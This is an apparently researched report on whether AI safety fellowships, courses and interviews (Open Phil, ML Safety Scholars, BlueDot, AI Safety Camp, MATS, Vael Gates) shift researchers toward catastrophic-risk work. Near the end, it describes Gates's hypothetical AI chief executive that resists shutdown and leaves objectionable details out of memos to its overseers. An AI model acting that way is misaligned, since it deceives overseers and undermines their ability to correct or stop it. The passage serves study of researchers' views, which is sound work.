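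Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, said on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. She was replying to a commenter who had treated them as such, and who answered that the case for funding them must then be quite different. Olsson had said she would not set out the whole case, so her explanation is incomplete on this point. If the fellows were not expected to do safety research, the programme needed some other way to reduce risk. For example, a future professor who takes safety seriously might supervise students who work on it. That could be a good reason to fund someone, but a follow-up of fellows' own research topics would miss the benefit.

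By 2022, more of the entrants were already interested in AI alignment. Lauro Langosco named it as his main research interest, and Erik Jenner wanted methods for aligning AI with human values that could work for "arbitrarily powerful" future systems. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) mentions earlier work or internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre in Berkeley, for three of the eleven fellows. If many of the 2022 class now work on catastrophic risk, most of them had started moving towards that work before the fellowship began.

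A funding partnership explains only part of the change between 2018 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, who also held its Vitalik Buterin fellowships. The institute says its doctoral fellowship is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, or who already have a doctoral place and would otherwise lack funding for such work. Four of those five fellows mentioned human values or preferences, but so did three of the other six, compared with none of the seven fellows in 2018. The descriptions don't show whether the applicants or the people choosing them had changed.

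The descriptions are only a few sentences long, and the sorting is rough. Johannes Treutlein is in the middle column although he wanted AI systems to stay safe "with increasing capabilities", which is closer to catastrophic risk than some of the projects on human preferences. Students also know who is funding them, which may affect how they describe their work. Zhijing Jin described using causal inference to make language models more robust and explainable, and called this part of "inner alignment", which concerns whether a model really adopts the goal its training was meant to give it. That may be why she did the work, but a student relabelling an existing project for a safety funder would describe it the same way.

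The 2018 class is the best for detecting a change of topic, because four of its seven members started with no stated safety topic. The 2022 class is nearly useless for this.

### How to classify a later career

A follow-up needs its coding rule before anyone looks at the careers, or the coder will be tempted to adjust the rule for famous names. The rule here uses a fellow's published work and current job, and ignores guesses about belief:

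- *Catastrophic-risk work* means research, engineering or management mainly intended to measure or reduce the risk of mass death, extinction or loss of control.
- *Other safety or reliability work* covers robustness, interpretability, fairness and similar subjects without that main purpose.
- *Other research* covers remaining academic or scientific work.
- *Capability work* is mainly intended to make AI systems more powerful, and includes running a company that builds them.
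- *Not traceable* applies only after someone has looked for a personal website, a publication list and an employer, and found none of them.

When a person fits two categories, the coder uses the one that covers most of their work. Aidan Gomez and Andrew Ilyas, both from the 2019 class, are examples of how the rule works and where it is hard to apply.

Gomez was a doctoral student at Oxford and a student researcher at Google Brain when he joined the fellowship. His description said he was looking for ways to scale single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters" and took a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine-learning applications. He is now chief executive of Cohere, which sells large language models to businesses and had revenue of $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). In September 2026 he argued that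 Canada could become a data-centre superpower (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower*). Under the rule, his work at Cohere counts as capability work.

In November 2026 Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE, a company whose software finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and said one of AISLE's founders would lead research on AI security. This security work doesn't change Gomez's category, because Cohere's main business is building and selling models.

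Fortune (2023) quoted Gomez as calling it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating whether a superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity. He considered such a takeover exceptionally improbable. He had passed a selection process that asked for interest in AI's long-term impacts, so such interest doesn't imply prioritizing catastrophic risk. His case also shows that, as one would expect, the fellowship did not reliably persuade people. He joined to work on scale, and his company works on scale, so his case is poor evidence that the fellowship changed him in either direction.

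Ilyas began the fellowship as a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted to build robust and reliable learning systems and to understand the principles behind modern machine-learning methods. Five years later, Stanford Statistics' *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* (2024) announced his next post and described his aim as finding general principles for "predictable, reliable" machine learning. He has since become a professor at Carnegie Mellon. His topic has barely changed, and it counts as other safety or reliability work under the rule.

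But he can also explain that work in terms of existential safety. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Andrew Ilyas*, he answers the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" He wrote that people have trouble anticipating how models will fail until it is too late, and that predictability is fundamental to AI having a good long-term effect on humanity. The question assumes that he cares, but robustness researchers don't need to make this argument to do their work, so his answer suggests that he sees a link between his research and the largest risks. It doesn't show when he came to see that link.

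A third fellow, Aditi Raghunathan, was a second-year student at Stanford when she joined the 2018 class. She wanted machine learning to be provably reliable and fair, "especially in the presence of adversaries", and both of her later grants from Open Philanthropy were for robustness research. She too belongs under other safety or reliability work. There was no visible shift in her priorities, but her career may be the most successful of these three if the aim was to build up academic robustness research.

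### The tally so far

This reference's own count of later careers includes only Gomez and Ilyas from the 2019 and 2020 classes. Under the main rule, one is counted in capability work, one in other safety or reliability work, and neither in catastrophic-risk work. The other six members of the 2019 class and all ten from 2020 have not been coded yet, which does not mean they are untraceable. Most of the 2019 descriptions point to a personal website, so anyone could extend the count.

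The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Gomez | Ilyas |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule: published work and current job | Capability work | Other safety or reliability work |
| Stricter rule: general reliability research does not count as safety unless it studies attacks or dangerous failures | Capability work | Other research |
| Looser rule: a researcher's own statement about existential safety is enough | Capability work | Catastrophic-risk work |

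A coder could place Ilyas in any of three of the five categories based on the same experiments. The 2019 class had many reliability researchers, so its success rate could be low or high depending on one sentence in the coder's instructions. Raghunathan's work on adversarial examples would still count under the stricter rule because it deals with attacks, though her motives may be no different from Ilyas's.

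Only two of the eight fellows in the 2019 class have been coded, which is too few to support a success rate. Even under the main rule, the true share of that class in catastrophic-risk work could be anything from 0% to 75%, depending on the other six. For the two classes together, the range is 0% to 89%. These ranges are almost as wide as they would be with no data, but the gap is easier to fix than a low response rate to a survey. One careful person could code all eighteen careers in perhaps two days, and a second could code them independently to see how often the two disagree.

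A better analysis would code all 41 fellows and put each person's category at entry beside their later one. A count of fellows who later worked on safety would include both someone who moved from poker algorithms to testing models for dangerous abilities and someone who was already working on alignment, though only the first changed topic.

### What the fellowship itself changed

Even a complete tally would not show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, which is unusually hard to guess for this programme. Some fellows did not need the money. Lydia Liu already held a Microsoft fellowship when she joined in 2019, and Bergal's 2021 call explicitly welcomed students with other funding who liked the programme's mission and community. The fellowship could hardly have determined whether these students did a doctorate, but it could still have influenced them through the other fellows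 or by freeing them from a supervisor's project.

Some fellows were also connected to Open Philanthropy through their advisers. Percy Liang, whose research Open Philanthropy supported in 2017 and 2021, advised Raghunathan and later Qian Huang of the 2022 class. Jacob Steinhardt, who received a grant for his students in 2019, was one of three advisers to Meena Jagadeesan of the 2021 class. If one of these students now works on catastrophic risk, the adviser may deserve more credit than the fellowship. Someone evaluating the professors' grants could also count the same student as a result of those grants.

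The fellowship might have increased capability work, since independent money makes it easier for a student to work on making networks larger. There is no evidence that this happened with Gomez, who already had a place at Google Brain and would probably have continued anyway. But a fair evaluation would consider all the fellows' careers and count capability work against the program, rather than counting only the people who moved into safety.

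Open Philanthropy's files could help with most of this. It rejected more than 730 applications in 2018, 2019 and 2021 alone. As with the 2015 competition, the most useful comparison is with the finalists who narrowly missed out.

Suppose the funder traced all 41 fellows and the 41 finalists who came closest to winning, and found that 16 of the fellows (39%) and 8 of the finalists (20%) worked on catastrophic risk. The gap would be about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. Comparing a single class of eight fellows with eight finalists would give a standard error of more than 20 points, which is too large to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

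Suppose staff had also scored every finalist's interest in AI's long-term impacts, and that only 20 of the 41 rejected finalists scored as high as the typical fellow. If 6 of those 20 (30%) now work on catastrophic risk, the gap falls to 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. In this invented case, much of the apparent effect came from choosing people who were already interested, but without the scores the funder would have credited it to the stipend and the gatherings.

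The scores would also be useful because a follow-up that begins years later has to ask people what they used to believe, and people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Applications written in 2018 record what applicants said at the time. A researcher could hide the names, have two readers rate each application for concern about catastrophic risk, and then ask the applicants how concerned they are today. Applicants may have exaggerated their interest to win a fellowship, but winners and finalists had the same reason to do so, so exaggeration would distort a comparison between the two groups less than it would distort the change measured in either group over time.

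Some of the finalists will have found other money for safety research, perhaps from the Future of Life Institute, whose fellowships began in 2021. The comparison would then measure the Open Phil fellowship against the next-best offer rather than against no funding. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to run such a programme, but it could make a useful fellowship look weak if several funders were competing for the same students.

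### The end of the programme

Bergal made the last call in October 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists no class after the one it announced in April 2022. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fellowship or a reason for ending it.

Staff turnover is the most likely explanation. In *New roles on my team*, a 2023 hiring post, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the funder's technical AI team had lost nearly all its staff. Daniel Dewey, who had investigated the grants for the 2018, 2019 and 2021 classes, left in 2021, as did Olsson and their manager, Nick Beckstead. Bergal then looked after the fellowship and other small grants before moving full-time to a different team. Cotra began making grants in October 2022 and was soon busy with emergency funding for projects that had lost their support when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

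The 2022 announcement fits this account. It kept the broad mandate but dropped the earlier sentence about gathering the fellows once or twice a year. Those gatherings needed more staff time than any other part of the programme and were perhaps the part most likely to change anyone's mind.

A shortage of money is a less likely reason. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years. The last class of fellows cost less than a tenth of that. Open Philanthropy may also have decided that the fellowship was a poor way to reduce risk, or that students who wanted to work on safety no longer needed a special programme. Cotra's post doesn't discuss either possibility.

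The turnover also helps explain the missing evaluation. When the last class began, the first fellows were only four years into their funding, and the people who had chosen them and knew what the selection was meant to achieve had left. Dewey could probably still say what would have counted as success in 2018, and it would be worth asking him before anyone codes the other careers.

The Future of Life Institute is not taking fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction. Its doctoral fellows had to say at the start that they planned to work on existential safety, or that they needed the money to do so. If the institute publishes what became of them, we will see how many people keep working on catastrophic risk after choosing it. The Open Phil classes of 2018 and 2019 could show how many people take it up after starting in other areas, and Open Philanthropy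 still has the names of everyone it turned down.

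## What became of people who took safety courses and fellowships?

Organisers of short courses and fellowships have published more about their alumni than funders of doctoral students have. Most of these programmes told applicants that catastrophic risk was the reason for the work. ML Safety Scholars, which the Center for AI Safety ran in the summer of 2022, was framed more like safety-adjacent work. Its students spent at least half their time on ordinary machine learning, and the safety part followed the Center's technical syllabus.

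### A technical course for people who were already interested

The programme paid students, mostly undergraduates, up to $4,500 to study online for about ten weeks. They covered machine learning and then deep learning, took the Center's Introduction to ML Safety course, and could finish with a project. Over 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, by the programme's manager, Thomas Woodside, reported that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out.

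All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, which the Center required before paying the final stipend. Forty-four (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important.

The dropouts did not take this survey, so the share of all 104 students who came to think AI safety more important could be anywhere from 42%, if no dropouts did, to 82%, if they all did. The true figure is probably below the graduates' 70%, since few of the reasons for leaving suggest growing enthusiasm. Twelve dropouts wanted to spend the time on other things, eight had plagiarised, and four never handed in the first assignment or contacted the staff. But thirteen left for personal, family or health reasons, and some of them may have been as impressed as the graduates.

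The answers are also about AI safety in general, so a student who came to care more about unreliable medical software could truthfully have given the same answer as the 44. In the same survey, the Center asked graduates about existential risk from AI, but it asked only once, at the end of the course, so their answers cannot show whether their views changed.

The students' backgrounds limit what can be concluded from the result more than the dropouts do. Woodside advertised the programme through effective-altruist groups and on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people had discussed AI catastrophe for years. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members rank AI risk among the top priorities. Only a "small group" of those admitted had no background in effective altruism.

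Among the graduates, 90% had already had contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed a reading course on it. About six graduates had no earlier contact, so at least 38 of the 44 who came to think AI safety more important had already had such contact. The programme apparently strengthened an interest that most of its students already had, so it hardly tests what happens to a robustness researcher who thinks the whole subject is far-fetched.

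The students also met the catastrophic-risk argument early. Their weekly readings included Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Carlsmith was one of the guest speakers. Woodside later thought the programme should have included more counterarguments. A reading list that favours one side could raise concern that fades when students encounter the counterarguments, so it would help to know what the 44 thought a year later.

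Woodside planned a follow-up survey of participants for spring 2023, which the retrospective calls "the real test of our program." The Center does not appear to have published any results, and it did not run the programme again.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes ML Safety Scholars as discontinued and superseded by the Introduction to ML Safety course. Its estimates rest mostly on quick guesses by staff and outside practitioners, and none of the evidence is about alumni careers. The staff assumed that the programme would make only a small difference to how relevant its students' later research was, and this assumption lowered the programme's estimated value more than any other. The staff may have been right, but they could have checked by asking former students.

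A survey in spring 2023 would have been too early to reveal much about careers. About 85% of the graduates were still undergraduates that year, so the Center would have learned about internships and intentions. First-year students at the time would normally have finished their degrees by summer 2026. The Center published the graduates' names, so anyone could now look up all 63, but nobody can check whether the 44 were the ones who went into safety research, because the survey was anonymous.

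In 2023 the Center for AI Safety ran Introduction to ML Safety as a separate eight-week online course. It required a solid background in deep learning, so the students were closer to machine-learning researchers than the undergraduates of 2022 were. But recruitment again favoured people already interested in AI safety. An effective-altruist website carried the notice for *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, the notice for the summer cohort, described the target audience as people who wanted an empirical research career in AI safety.

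That fits oddly with *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, where the organisers had said they could not take openness to existential risk for granted. They had built the course for sceptical researchers but, at least for these two cohorts, sought students who were not sceptical. The Center for AI Safety's review of 2023, *AISN #28*, reports that the cohorts "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and engineers to AI safety. It counts the people reached but gives no figure for how many finished, changed their minds or changed topic.

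The course materials are also free online. If a robustness specialist found the lectures there, was convinced by them and moved to catastrophic-risk work, the organisers would have achieved what they hoped for, but their figures would not include that person.

### How many would have come anyway?

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, has done more than the Center to trace its former students. Its 2022 alignment course openly aimed to teach people about AI alignment, motivate them to work on it and help them find a way to contribute. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people.

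BlueDot Impact judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety. Each application included a CV or LinkedIn profile and a description of the applicant's experience and career plans. Two years later, BlueDot Impact checked each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and it sent alumni a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full time.

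This is better evidence than the ML Safety Scholars survey because BlueDot had a record of what people were doing before the course and kept everyone it had accepted in the denominator, including people who later lost interest. But its own staff did the coding, and they judged motives partly from what people wrote about themselves online. A researcher who had merely relabelled robustness work as safety research could have met the coding criteria. BlueDot does not report how many alumni answered the survey or whether a second person checked the coding.

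BlueDot takes full credit for only a small part of the increase. Of the 105 people who entered the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. They make up at most 6% of the people it accepted. BlueDot says it sped up the careers of the 85 and helped them do better work.

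The 6% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because ChatGPT appeared between the application forms and the survey, and may have drawn in some of the 20 regardless of any course. It could be too low because the 85 had only tentative plans, which people often abandon. If the course kept ten of them from giving up, BlueDot should have credited itself with 30 people rather than 20.

BlueDot has not published how many of the 342 had no interest in a safety career when they applied, which is the most useful number for the question of recruiting outsiders. The 20 who entered the field would represent a conversion rate of 20% if there were 100 such people, and 10% if there were 200. BlueDot could work this out from its application forms in an afternoon or two, and could also identify the applicants who were already machine-learning researchers.

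It would be harder to tell how much of the course each person took, because BlueDot did not reliably track attendance in 2022 and did not know who was doing the readings. Someone who accepted a place, read nothing and later got a safety job would still be counted among the 123.

AI Safety Camp brings people interested in AI safety into small research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used two methods, which gave rather different results.

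The evaluators traced 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one of them (21%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. After a closer look, the evaluators removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight (8%) who had plausibly changed direction.

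They also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies out of 249. Four respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Among all participants, the share who found the camp pivotal could be anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the 225 who didn't reply did, to 92%, if all of them did. With only four such answers, each one affects the result a lot, and one came from a co-founder of Arb.

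Arb Research trusted the 8% figure most and settled on a range of 5–10%. BlueDot's 6% falls within that range, although the two organisations studied different programmes and defined success differently. A reasonable guess is that about one in fifteen participants in an openly framed introductory programme joins the field and would not have done so otherwise. Both programmes drew mainly on people who already had some interest. The rate for ordinary machine-learning researchers could be lower because they are less receptive, or higher because fewer of them would have joined anyway.

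Arb's method would also miss the researchers who matter most here, because it excludes people with earlier AI research, which makes sense for counting new researchers. A robustness specialist with ten papers who attended the camp and then switched to catastrophic risk would have failed the initial publication test. If someone similar had passed, Arb would have removed them after a closer look.

### Alumni who do not answer

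MATS is a fellowship that pairs people with experienced safety researchers as mentors. It is open about its purpose and selects people who already share it. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, said the ideal applicant has a good knowledge of alignment research, previous technical research experience and strong motivation to work on alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk".

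In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping an AI system safe even if its aims are harmful), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The often-quoted figure of 78% combines these two groups.

Because 54% of alumni did not reply, the share of all alumni in alignment work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. If only jobs and internships count, the range is 23% to 77%. Independent research is a real way to contribute, but people often use the term for the period between a fellowship and a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile.

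The survey gives even weaker evidence about how many alumni went into capability work. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported doing so, a figure MATS corrected from 7%. Two more alumni of the same programmes gave that answer too late to be included in the statistics. In the job descriptions they gave MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which most people classifying these jobs would not count as capability work.

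Kidd says MATS accepts about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejects are very capable researchers or engineers, some of whom have done safety research. He thinks that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically have to apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answers their emails. People who would do that are already committed to safety work. If Kidd is right, MATS mostly makes committed people more effective, which may be very valuable, rather than changing their priorities.

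A larger 2025 survey is consistent with this. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, none of the named answers was a change of mind about risk. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21).

The career figures from the same survey are less usable. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 respondents by cohort. Between 83% and 100% of each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% of the 106, yet the written summary gives "50–80%+". In the most recent cohort, all 18 respondents are listed as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), and 94% are also listed as working at a safety organisation. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or there was a coding error.

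MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS counts 446 fellows over four years. If it could have surveyed about that many, 28% replied and the views of the other 72% are unknown. The share of all fellows who hold a given view could then lie anywhere in a range about 72 percentage points wide, compared with 54 points for the smaller 2024 survey.

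MATS also says in that call that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, a wider category than alignment research. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by outside researcher Christopher Clay, reached a similar figure without relying on a survey. Clay collected 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from the GovAI fellowship, which works on AI governance, and about 80% of the alumni appeared to be working in AI safety. Clay produced the number quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

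The profiles came from people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, who Clay estimates are perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. If a third list it, the true share in AI safety could be from 27% to 93%, and if half do, from 40% to 90%. A reader of the post suspected that people who have left the field are less likely to list the fellowship, since few of their new colleagues would recognise the name. Senior safety researchers may also remove it to avoid unwanted messages, but the reader thought this was less common.

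Another rough estimate from the same project is that 4.5% of fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of these will have been doing policy or security work, so the figure isn't a count of people in capability work. The estimate could also be too low, because someone who trained in alignment and now builds products has little reason to advertise the training.

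The dataset also suggests that double counting, which is possible with grants, could be common among fellowships, because 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Introductory courses add to the overlap. Kidd wanted MATS applicants to know the material from the reading course that 29% of the ML Safety Scholars graduates had completed, or from a similar one.

Surveying only the people who stayed can be even more misleading. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, written by the organisers of a university group, estimates that more than 90% of the group's engaged members and organisers had taken its introductory fellowship, but that less than 20% of those who took the fellowship became engaged members. A safety team that asked its staff which courses they had taken could get a similarly high figure even if four in five of the courses' students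 had not stayed involved.

### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | Framing | Interest before joining | Outcome measured | People covered | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | Technical label, with readings on existential risk | 90% of graduates had met effective altruism or AI safety | Belief: 70% of graduates thought AI safety more important | All 63 graduates, none of the 41 dropouts | None |
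| Introduction to ML Safety, 2023 | Technical syllabus, advertised for safety careers | Probably high, not reported | Attendance: about 100 people | Not applicable | None |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | Open | 5% already in the field; most later entrants wanted to join | Job: 36% in AI safety | All 342 people accepted, through web searches and a survey | None; staff judged who would have come anyway |
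| AI Safety Camp, three camps | Open | Mostly interested already | Publications: 21% began publishing, 8% plausibly changed direction | 101 people traced | None; evaluators judged each case |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Open | High, by selection | Work: 78% in alignment | 46% of alumni | None |
| MATS, 2025 survey | Open | High, by selection | Employer: 83–100% by cohort, or "50–80%+" | Roughly 28% of fellows | None |
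| Clay, nine fellowships | Mostly open | 12% had done an earlier fellowship | Work: about 80% in AI safety | Perhaps a third to a half of alumni | None |

MATS's 78% can't be meaningfully compared with the Center's count of 100 people onboarded to argue for open framing. The 70% of ML Safety Scholars graduates who moved in the right direction also can't be meaningfully compared with the 36% of students BlueDot found in the field to argue for safety-adjacent framing, because the first figure measures a change of opinion reported in the last week of a course and the second counts jobs two years later.

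Participants in the programmes were at different career stages, so comparing their outcomes would be misleading even if every programme had measured jobs. Half of the ML Safety Scholars graduates were in their first or second year of university when the programme ended. Most MATS respondents had at least a master's degree, and 20% had a doctorate. A fellowship for people about to take a job will nearly always place more of them than a summer course for teenagers, whatever framing the programmes use.

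The framings also differed less in practice than in name. The Center recruited for its technical courses on the same sort of websites where an openly framed programme would advertise, and its students almost certainly knew why it was offering them. If the Center had called the 2022 programme "Preventing AI Catastrophe", it might well have admitted many of the same people. The table therefore has no row for a technically framed programme whose members were mostly new to AI safety, and the argument for safety-adjacent framing depends on that case.

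BlueDot and Arb tried to separate people who changed direction from those already moving in that direction. This reduced BlueDot's count of new entrants from 105 to 20 and Arb's count of new authors from 21 to eight. MATS and Clay have published no similar adjustment. MATS selects for motivation more strictly than either introductory programme, so its adjustment would probably be larger.

### Programmes for established researchers

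Nearly all of this evidence is about students and early-career people. The researchers that safety-adjacent outreach targets often have a doctorate, a publication record and a research topic they like. About 14 of the 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey had a doctorate, but MATS does not report their careers separately. Clay's dataset includes 31 people from PIBBS, a fellowship aimed at researchers with doctoral training, but the 80% figure covers all nine fellowships together.

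The Center for AI Safety has run activities for people further along in their careers. In 2023 it hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months, and they wrote 21 papers on AI safety and related subjects. Around 300 researchers came to each of the ML safety socials it helped organise at two leading machine-learning conferences. The Center reports the number of papers and attendees. It would be interesting to know how many of the philosophers still work on AI, since they had an established field to return to, but they may not resemble machine-learning researchers.

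The conference socials come closest to reaching the researchers this report is about, because a robustness researcher can attend one with no interest in catastrophic risk. But attendees do not usually fill in a form about their beliefs, so the Center would have had little to compare their later work with.

The Center could learn more from its computing cluster, which it opened in February 2023 to give safety researchers free access to expensive hardware. By November that year, the cluster had about 200 users working on 63 projects. Seventy percent of the labs that answered its user survey said their project would not have been possible at the same scale without the cluster. Their answers don't show whether the researchers had wanted to do this work before they got access. But the users' earlier papers are public, so the Center could check how many had already worked on safety. It could also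 check how many carried on after their project ended.

Neither the Center nor anyone else who runs programmes for established machine-learning researchers appears to have published such a follow-up in 2026. The most detailed new material is MATS's analysis of its own admissions, which includes the 2025 survey. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. MATS scored applicants to the main technical track on research skills (50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%).

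It also reduced the research scores of applicants whose experience was less relevant to the mentors they had chosen. Applicants with direct experience kept their full research score, those with adjacent experience kept 85% of it, and those with distant experience kept 60%. An applicant with distant experience who would otherwise have scored 80 out of 100 for research would therefore get 48, lowering their overall score by 16 points. This is a sensible way to find people who can contribute within a few months, but it makes the programme less likely to admit the outsiders an evaluator could learn most from.

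MATS can use the scores to identify the rejected applicants who came closest to admission, the same kind of comparison group that Open Philanthropy has in its files. To learn about outsiders, MATS would also need to know which applicants were unconvinced about catastrophic risk when they applied. Each year would have so few of them that MATS would probably have to combine several cohorts.

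## Does hearing the catastrophic-risk argument later change what researchers do?

For safety-adjacent recruitment to lead researchers to prioritize catastrophic risk, those who join through a robustness grant or a technical syllabus must later hear the argument about that risk and be influenced by it. Most course and fellowship alumni were already interested when they applied, so the most useful evidence on whether this happens comes from researchers who had not asked to hear the argument.

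In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the catastrophic-risk argument to them and discussed their objections. About five months later, Gates emailed most of them to ask whether the conversation had changed anything.

### Who agreed to talk

Gates found 92 of the interviewees among people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five were mostly senior researchers whose opinions about safety Gates particularly wanted to hear. In a June talk, Gates (2022) said the first email had left out the risks of advanced AI "to avoid biasing the sample". Gates later described the email as offering money for an interview about how active researchers see AI and its future, with sample questions about AI's largest benefits and risks and what the researcher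 would like colleagues to believe.

Gates recalled that the reply rate was usually below 5%, so 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails. Only the people who received the email could have been randomly selected, although the project's website, *Interviews*, uses "randomly selected" to describe the 92 who were interviewed. Gates thought that those who replied were friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help, or earn the money.

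None of these traits has an obvious connection with worry about AI, so the interviewees are a better sample of outsiders than the ML Safety Scholars graduates. Still, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of alignment, though only three people said they already worked on alignment. Doctoral students were the largest group, with 38 people, and the median age was about 30.

### The argument and the first reactions

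Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had three core questions. Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, including running a company, and if so when.

The second question used an imaginary AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Engineers find it hard to express such goals in mathematics that a system can optimise, so the AI may pursue something slightly different from what its owner meant. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

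In the third question, Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have a reason to resist being shut off, and whether that was dangerous. In this scenario, the same AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever they would object to. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. AI safety writers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*.

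Gates also argued back. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system as clever as a person might expect this and prepare for it. The interviews therefore tested the effect of talking with a friendly, well-prepared advocate, which is probably more persuasive than reading a chapter in a syllabus.

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that AI of this kind would arrive. Fifty-five accepted the argument about designers' intentions and 55 the one about shutdown, though not all were the same people. These counts include anyone who ever agreed, even if they also disagreed. Common objections were that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that developers would test systems before releasing them, and that humans have conflicting values too. Seventeen people thought deliberate misuse was a bigger problem.

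Some people changed their answers as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might.

The interviewees most relevant to safety-adjacent recruitment are the 17 whose websites or Google Scholar profiles listed robustness, interpretability, privacy, fairness or other safety-related subjects. Fourteen of them (82%) accepted the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 53% of the other interviewees who gave an answer. Twelve (71%) accepted the shutdown argument. This supports the idea that people in neighbouring technical subjects are more receptive to these arguments. But the group also included anyone who already worked on the safety of advanced AI, so some of them may have been persuaded before Gates interviewed them.

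### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, first asking permission to release their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed to this. Gates then asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work.

Eighty-two of the 86 people replied (95%). Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work. Whatever the other four would have answered, the figures for all 86 would lie between 49% and 53% for beliefs and between 14% and 19% for actions. These ranges are far narrower than those for the MATS surveys.

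The answers are hard to interpret because a "lasting effect" could mean either more or less concern about catastrophic risk. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 (60%) of the other 35. The gap could easily be due to chance, but at least some of the 42 who reported an effect had rejected a central part of the case. They may have become more worried, become surer that the argument fails, or found a new question to think about.

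"New action" is a broad term. Gates sent interviewees reading material afterwards, so someone who read a paper on alignment could truthfully have answered yes, as could someone who raised the subject at a lab meeting, added a paragraph about misuse to an article or started a new research project. If we take the answers at face value, at most 12 of the 82 had changed their research topic because of the interview by July, and the real number was probably much lower. Others may have changed topic later.

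Gates would have had to email more than 1,700 researchers to find the 86 people, so the 12 who acted were less than 1% of those invited. An organiser trying to reach a whole field this way should consider that figure as well as the 15%.

In the interview, seven of the 12 had said they would not be interested in working on alignment, and there was no clear answer on record for the other five. Thirteen other interviewees had expressed interest, usually on condition that they could learn more or find a specific research question. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action.

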